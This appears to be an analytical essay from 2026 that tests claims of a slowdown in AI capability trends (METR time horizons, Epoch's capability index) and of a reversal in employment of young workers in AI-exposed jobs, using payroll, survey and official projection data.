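METR had also tried logistic curves and found inflection points far in the future. Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve gave a different result mainly because they minimized the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows how each method treats two mistakes.

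| | Measured horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve is twice too high for GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 29 | 0.48 |
| Curve is 10 percent too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | 299 | 0.009 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small miss on the newest model counts ten times as much as the large miss on GPT-4, but in logarithms it counts about a fiftieth as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. A logistic curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours and an inflection in June 2025 can pass close to all the 2025 models, but it puts GPT-4's time horizon at well under a minute.

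Growth seemed to slow over the last few models. Horizons rose from 56 minutes to 138 between February and August 2025, about 15 minutes a month, and then to 173 by November, about 10 minutes a month. But METR's interval for the 173-minute estimate ran from 81 to 411 minutes, which was too wide to tell whether growth had slowed.

Ge and colleagues reported that their S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favors the S-curve for two reasons. They scored both curves in minutes, the unit they had used to fit the S-curve. They also scored them on the same 15 models they had used for fitting, which gives the S-curve an advantage because it has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. They acknowledged both problems and said the comparison wasn't fair.

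The two-part curve was fitted to the models' successes and failures on the tasks, so it doesn't have the same fault. But its plateau comes from the choice of formula. If both components must follow S-curves, their total has to level off, and the data can only influence when.

Their stated aim was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to offer a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right about the fragility, since 15 noisy horizons could not rule out a plateau. But they also gave a series, a direction and two dates, so their claim can be checked.

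### What happened next

In December, seven weeks before the paper appeared, METR published a time horizon above the ceiling of the paper's simple S-curve. The horizon was for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five days after the last model in the fit.

| AI model | Date | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last in the fit | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | 1.4 to 6.9 |
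| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 |

The first row uses METR's older task set, and the other rows use the newer one. The interval for Opus 4.5 alone still extended below three and a half hours, but with Opus 4.6 it no longer did.

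The two-part curve's prediction of a plateau held up longer, but the curve was also wrong about the months before the plateau. It matched a trend in which the horizon doubles every 196 days, which would have taken it from 2.9 hours to a little over 6 by July 2026. Mythos Preview had passed that level in March, even at the low end of its interval, so the horizon was growing faster than the trend.

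People who expected fast growth also made forecasts that were too low. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15. By March this already felt "much too conservative," she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The figure for Opus 4.6 is somewhat suspect because it depends on a handful of tasks and on how METR fits its curve. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a fifth, then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the result. Using only the tasks METR keeps private cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Other shapes for the success curve cut recent horizons by up to 35 percent. Another test counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter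 than 15 minutes. This improved its record but lowered its horizon to 9 hours, because its actual failures on easy tasks had stretched the fitted curve.

Most of these changes would lower the newest horizons, so growth since late 2025 has probably been somewhat slower than the table suggests. But seven hours is still twice the ceiling of the simple S-curve.

### When a test runs out of long tasks

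The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR called measurements in that range "unstable" and stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or longer, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest.

A rough calculation shows that we can learn little from such a test. It assumes that each of the 31 long tasks takes 12 hours and keeps β at 0.6, which is close to the value for Opus 4.6.

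| True time horizon | Long tasks solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17 |
| 32 hours | 20 |
| 64 hours | 23 |
| 128 hours | 25 |
| 256 hours | 27 |

Luck in the choice of tasks moves these counts by 2 or 3 either way, about as much as a doubling of the true horizon does. Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, because a model tends to either always pass or always fail a given task.

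If progress stopped at 64 hours, the next few models would score around 23, and their fitted horizons would vary between perhaps 30 and 130 hours. If progress sped up and the horizon reached 128 hours, the results could look the same. A saturated test can show that a new model is better than one from a year ago, but not whether the rate of improvement has changed.

METR added its last point to the old chart on 8 May 2026. The two-part curve had its inflection point on 6 June and split from the exponential in early July, so the predicted plateau fell in months when the chart had no usable new points.

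METR replaced the test on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a new set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and that ability is still growing exponentially on work that a program can check. So the plateau didn't happen when predicted, and the call was a false alarm under the rules for scoring reversal calls.

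METR also added tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse on them. It asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are too new to have a trend, so nobody can say whether ability on them is rising faster or flattening.

### Whether every doubling is worth the same

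Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models in October. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved and estimated its shape from the results.

Difficulty for an AI turned out to be nearly flat across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on METR's chart. The paper's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 scores tried. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fall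 in that range.

They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and their estimates for the strongest models nearly match METR's. They also measured each model's ability directly, without using human task times, and after rescaling, this measure tracked METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's numbers may therefore measure ability well even where they poorly predict which tasks a model can do.

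This matters most for the longer tasks that METR has started to use. When the paper came out, nobody knew whether difficulty rises steeply or hardly at all with human time beyond 30 hours. If it rises steeply, horizons will grow more slowly even if AI improves as fast as before, and the chart will show a plateau caused by the tasks. If it hardly rises, the chart will show a false speed-up. An analyst has to plot difficulty against human time first to tell either effect from a real break in the trend.

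### Testing for a speed-up

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration rather than a plateau in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores through December 2025 and found that growth had risen from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The best estimate for when growth sped up was 8 April 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

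That interval ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, although Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models. The method probably explains the mismatch. It fits two connected lines, which can change slope but can't jump, so if reasoning models raised scores suddenly, the second line has to start climbing early to reach the new level. The evidence is also weaker than the precise date suggests. There were only 17 record scores, and the information criteria that Epoch AI reports imply an F-statistic of about 10, slightly above the threshold of 8.68 that applies when the break date is found by searching.

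Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stronger test. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date.

The researchers then ran a series of hindcasts. They fitted each curve to the early data, which for the index ran up to June 2024, and forecast the later scores. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. They judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months, so an extra parameter helped a curve only if it improved the forecasts.

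On three of the four measures, accelerating curves fit better than a single straight line. The best fit on those three used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish its size. A single line fit WeirdML best, possibly because that benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers have not trained for. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

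The result has two weaknesses. Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the field when it gave them their own line, just as Kahn and Rich knew how the 1990s had turned out when they designed their productivity model. Also, none of the eight curves is an S-curve, and most can only hold steady or speed up, so the test compared steady progress with faster progress and was unlikely to favor a plateau.

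An update with data to 1 September 2026 put the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch AI also published a 90 percent band for the next record score, which can be used to estimate how soon a break in the trend would show. If record scores had been on the trend line in June 2026 and then stopped rising, they would have fallen below the band in about three months. If the growth rate halved, the break would show in about six months, and if it doubled, in about five, whereas a break in productivity growth takes years to show.

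Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September. If the record had stayed flat, it would have fallen below the band by mid-September. But OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anyone who called a plateau at the end of that summer would have been wrong within weeks.

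### Two objections

The index has no natural unit, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has one. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warmth, but nobody knows whether going from 130 points to 131 is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 161. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

Whether growth appears to speed up or slow down depends on the scale, but a decline remains a decline on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Suppose each point above 136 represented half as much real improvement as each point below it. Growth of 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 after would then become 6 and 7, and most of the speed-up would disappear.

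This objection is correct, but it weakens claims of a plateau as much as claims of a speed-up. It also applies less to the time horizon, whose unit has meaning outside the test. A model that can do a day's programming is more useful than one that can do ten minutes' worth, whatever the right scale for ability is. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that the unit is still imperfect.

The other objection is that the speed-up is real but temporary. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that a program marks as correct. This training started as a small part of the computing budget, so companies could expand it very quickly. Suppose it began at 1 percent of a fixed budget and grew tenfold a year. It would reach half the budget in about 20 months, and soon after that it could grow no faster than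 the budget itself. Ge and colleagues' S-curve for reasoning is based on much the same logic.

The trend so far cannot refute this argument. But the argument predicts a return to the older, slower growth, not a halt, and it assumes that companies find no new source of improvement in the meantime. The main question at the end of 2026 is whether AI itself has become such a source.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

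METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

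The estimate is based mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains.

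Epoch AI's public scores suggest a similar or lower figure for the whole field. The record score rose about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then 18 points a year until June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. Extending the second period to late October 2026 lowers the ratio to about 1.2, which is within the noise.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up at Anthropic, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

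Surveys of researchers are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up their work. In February, Anthropic staff typically said that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and on average they said Mythos Preview quadrupled it. Todd doubts these numbers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He concludes that help from AI was probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos.

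Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most direct case that the charts mislead. He compared extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A difference in level is unsurprising, because real work is messier than METR's tasks and METR expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, which is more relevant to detecting a break. Four months is a short period, but if the difference in growth continues, benchmarks and real work have separate trends, and a plateau in one might not show up in the other.

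Epoch AI's tests of its own work are consistent with this. In November it gave real tasks from its office to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### What each view now predicts

On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. Epoch AI's trend line for that date was at 167, with a band from 164 to 173, so the leaders were very close to it. Epoch AI had earlier scored Fable 5.1 at 164, so small gaps mean little.

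The line reaches 170 at the start of 2027. The table extends it from there under each hypothesis and shows how long record scores would take to leave the band after a change.

| Hypothesis | Points a year | Top score in January 2028 | Time to leave the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | 170 | 3 months |
| The boost from reasoning ends | 6 | 176 | 5 months |
| The trend since 2024 continues | 14 | 184 | Stays inside |
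| Speed-up of 1.4 times, METR's figure for all developers | 20 | 190 | More than a year and a half |
| Speed-up of 2 times, METR's estimate for Anthropic | 28 | 198 | 5 months |

One record outside the band would not show that the trend has changed, because about one in ten should fall outside by chance. Two or three in a row on the same side would be strong evidence of a change, and at the current pace of releases, that many new records should arrive within a few months.

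If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, they will reach nearly 70 hours by the end of the year and about 12 working weeks by the end of 2027. The plateau that Ge and colleagues described would now have to begin later and at a much higher level. METR can test whether growth continues or levels off only while its longest tasks exceed the models' time horizons, and timing a professional on a 12-week task is very expensive.

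## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI: a reversal call still being tested

AI models can now complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so software development is one of the first places to look for an effect on jobs. The number of American software developers grew for decades. In August 2025, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that the employment trend in occupations like this one had begun to reverse, starting with the youngest workers. By November, they estimated in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

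The researchers identify a series and a direction but give no dates, because they describe what has already happened rather than make a forecast. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the change. The call would be a false alarm if young people's employment in exposed jobs went back to growing about as fast as in other jobs.

### What the payroll records show

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. In the latest edition, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. They then split the occupations into five groups and compared employment growth by age.

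Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs grew about 10 percent.

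The headline figure has risen from 13 percent to 16 and then 19, which exaggerates how fast the gap has grown because the method changed. The 13 and 16 percent figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for conditions at each firm, while the 19 percent is the simple comparison above, which showed a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. The model's estimates were also sensitive to later changes in how the researchers processed the data.

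Firms mostly hired fewer people rather than cutting staff. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in other jobs. The researchers also used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell where AI did the task and showed no consistent pattern where it assisted. The fall was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at 19 percent for the most exposed jobs.

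### Other things that happened to the same jobs

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had spread. The table shows how much of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remains when the researchers compare occupations that are alike in one of these respects. The data come from firms with records back to 2018.

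| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Availability of remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. The timing is better evidence against rates as the cause, since the gap kept widening as rates levelled off and then fell.

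A change in tax law is another possible cause. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct all their research spending, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not test this directly, but their result hardly changes when they drop computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has kept widening since.

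Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues copied their method as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found the link.

Adjusting for education weakens the call the most, because it halves the gap. The researchers argue that the education difference may be part of AI's effect, since language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the larger, unadjusted figure is the right one. But if the pandemic harmed graduates' education, or employers lost interest in graduates for some other reason, the smaller, adjusted figure is closer to the truth. The payroll data can't easily separate these possibilities, because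 degree holders make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

Another problem is that the decline started before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It had fallen back to the 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since dropped about 17 points more. The decline was roughly 5 points a year both before and after the release, so a test for a change of slope might well find a break in 2020 and none in 2022.

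The researchers answer that if a pandemic boom had been wearing off, the decline should have stopped at the old level, but it went on for more than three years. This is a good reply to the boom explanation, but it doesn't rule out a slower cause that was already at work. The researchers name remote work and disrupted schooling as candidates alongside AI. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. That is early for ChatGPT to have caused them, since it came out at the end of that November.

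### The same gap after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the gap in public data. Their main source is the employment records that states collect from employers, which run to the end of 2025 and sort workers by industry and age. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44:

relative change = (young exposed ÷ young other) ÷ (older exposed ÷ older other)

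Each term is employment at the end of the period divided by employment at the start. Dividing by the older group removes the effect of anything that helped or hurt workers of all ages in exposed industries. The same formula was then applied to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and the years just after them.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–2009 recession and after | 2022 to end of 2025 |
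|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative change | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The recent fall confirms the direction of the decline found in the payroll study and is close to it in size. But the same industries showed almost the same fall twice before generative AI existed, so the pattern alone is not enough to establish that AI is the cause.

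Two details favor the call. The earlier falls came with recessions, unlike this one. The relative change nearly always stayed between −8 and +9 percent in 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that excluded the recession. Employment of older workers in exposed industries also fell in both earlier episodes but seems to have grown slightly this time, although the growth is within the margin of error.

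A third check gives weaker support for an AI effect. Meng and Chen shuffled the "exposed" label at random among industries in the same broad sector, and about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the actual one. Part of the apparent effect of AI may therefore come from something about whole sectors, such as finance or information.

They also used the government's monthly household survey through September 2026. The relative change was only −2 percent from November 2022 to June 2025, but −12 percent from July 2025 on. Over the whole period, young people's employment was flat in exposed occupations and grew 8 percent in other occupations, so in this survey the trend has slowed rather than reversed.

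The gap's late appearance in the survey doesn't contradict the payroll data. A gap that widened steadily to 15 percent by July 2025 would have averaged around 7 percent over the earlier period, and the survey has too few young workers to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 11 percent. The recent −12 percent estimate is also fragile. It shrank to −2 percent, indistinguishable from zero, when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

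Their work also complicates the finding about hiring. Some workers start and leave a job within the same quarter. If they are counted as both hires and departures, departures account for about four-fifths of the relative fall, but if they are left out, hiring accounts for about three-fifths. The net change is the same either way, so a claim that employers cut hiring rather than jobs depends partly on how these workers are counted.

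The American Community Survey, a larger government survey, raises doubts about the size of the effect. It shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP payroll data. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. The main difference is in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers gaining in exposed jobs. ADP's sample leans towards larger firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside it.

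### The mix of jobs across the whole economy

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale compared how fast the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed in similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they report that the mix has changed only marginally faster this time and that the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI have been steady, and unemployed people have not increasingly come from exposed jobs.

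This is strong evidence against mass displacement by mid-2025 but weak evidence about young workers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall among those workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs, which would barely change the overall mix. The researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a small disruption but detect a large one. The payroll study also found no mass displacement across the whole economy. Employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew about 4 percent from late 2022 to June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall.

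A separate review from Brookings goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That is fair on the question of whether AI is the cause, since the estimates shrink so much under some reasonable analytical choices. It is harder to defend on whether young workers are losing ground, because payroll data, state records and the household survey all suggest they are.

### Pay and labor's share of income

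The payroll study found little difference in pay between exposed and other jobs. However, a Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new college graduates with the most AI-exposed majors had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, which would explain the difference between the studies. The payroll researchers looked at base pay within occupations, and a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop doesn't lower the pay of programmers.

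Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite for workers of all ages. Across 321 occupations, they found real wage growth 6.7 percent lower after 2023 in those where people use AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. Pooling all ages would probably hide a fall limited to the youngest, so the employment result is compatible with the reversal call. The wage result is more puzzling, because the losses were concentrated among low earners such as service workers, while most writers on AI expect office workers to be affected first.

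If AI holds down pay, it will also lower labor's share of income, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the latest official figures. At that rate, a 1.4 percent rise in pay would lower a 55 percent share to about 54.5 percent. But the share is a poor test of the call, because it was already drifting down in the early 2000s and an investment boom that raises profits can lower it without replacing any workers.

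### What the official projections assume

Total American employment was 170.3 million in 2025, 10.9 percent higher than ten years before. BLS projects growth of only 3.5 percent by 2035, compared with 3.1 percent in its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau assumes technology and productivity will advance about as they have in the past, then adjusts its projections for individual occupations where it finds convincing evidence of a change. The bureau acknowledges that AI could progress faster than history suggests.

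BLS's adjustments for 2024–34 were modest. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* lists procurement clerks, credit checkers, legal secretaries and customer service representatives among the occupations where it expected weaker demand. Software developer jobs were projected to grow 16 percent, from 1,693,800 to 1,961,400, according to O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. A year later, BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lowered the projection to 10 percent for 2025–35. The number of developers had risen 1.4 percent in the meantime, almost exactly the old projected pace, so the cut probably reflects changed expectations about future growth.

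In customer service, this caution could mean missing a real decline. The Daily Herald reports that the number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to lose 141,800 jobs over the decade to 2035. The bureau advises against reading too much into yearly changes in its occupational counts, but if the fall was real, one year's loss nearly equalled the loss projected for the next ten. The bureau's forecasts for bank tellers had a similar fault.

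The projections also don't separate workers by age. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, 5 percent of whom leave each year, and employers replace them with 5,000 beginners. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, to 4,000 beginners a year, total employment falls only 1 percent in the first year and 8 percent after ten. A forecaster who watches only the total would take years to notice the change.

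In August 2026 BLS also began sorting occupations by exposure to AI. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that the categories do not forecast job growth or decline. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the bureau expects customer service jobs to shrink and web development jobs to grow nearly 4 percent. Web development could grow despite its exposure if cheaper websites bring in enough new orders, as cheaper cloth once did. A more serious limitation is that the theoretical ratings are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier, when the best models could manage programming tasks of only a few minutes. The payroll study's main measure has the same weakness.

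### What the crowd expects

Metaculus is a website where anyone can publish forecasts and receive a score for accuracy. On its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecast is that American employment will rise until about 2027 and then shrink. The table compares this forecast with the official projection, with the projected change spread evenly over the decade.

| Total employment compared with 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
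|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median | +1% | −0.5% | −4% |
| BLS projection, spread evenly | +0.7% | +1.7% | +3.5% |

The two forecasts, applied to 170.3 million jobs, differ by nearly 13 million jobs in 2035. The crowd also expects the unemployment rate for new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035, and median pay to grow even as employment falls.

Metaculus attributes most of the difference to AI, which is too much, because it treats the official figure as a baseline with little or no AI. BLS already included some positive and negative effects of AI, and total employment in 2014–2024 grew about twice as fast as BLS had projected, so the baseline may be too low. Metaculus has asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, which would be a better comparison, but has not yet published the results. It also warns that these questions have longer horizons than most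 of the questions in its track record.

One forecaster on the site uses photographic process workers to suggest a limit on how quickly an occupation can shrink. Their jobs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, after digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete. By that standard, total employment could fall 4 percent by 2035 without any occupation disappearing suddenly.

The 2027 figures can't be used to distinguish the two forecasts. By 2030 the forecasts differ by about 2 percent of employment, a gap that an ordinary recession alone could produce.

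### Readings that would settle it

We will know sooner whether the narrower call about young workers was right. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is still updating the payroll series on its *Canaries dashboard*, and the gap widened by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 23 percent by mid-2027. State employer records come out about three quarters late, so figures for all of 2026 should be available by autumn 2027.

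| Evidence | Date | Would support the call | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll gap, ages 22–25 | Mid-2027 | About 23 percent or more | Below 15 percent, its level in July 2025 |
| State employer records | Autumn 2027 | A further relative fall while older workers' employment holds up | A rise, as in most periods without a recession |
| Household survey | End of 2027 | A gap of 12 percent or more that survives equal weighting | A return to the near-zero gap of 2023–2025 |
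| BLS count of software developers | 2027, with the 2026–36 projections | A fall in the total, which would extend the call beyond the young | Growth of 1.5 percent a year or more |

A payroll gap that stays near 19 percent could mean either that employers had finished a one-time adjustment to AI or that a temporary shock had ended without the gap closing. A recession before the end of 2027 would invalidate the test, because the same relative fall appeared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

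None of these readings would show whether AI was the cause. To find out, Meng and Chen want employers' records of vacancies, new hires, decisions about whether to replace people who leave, and reasons for departures, linked to how much each employer was using AI beforehand. ADP removes firms' names from the data it shares, so researchers can't make that link with the payroll sample. The few studies with data on adoption have reached different results. American firms that took up generative AI slowed their junior hiring, while in Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no decline in early-career employment that they could tie to adoption.
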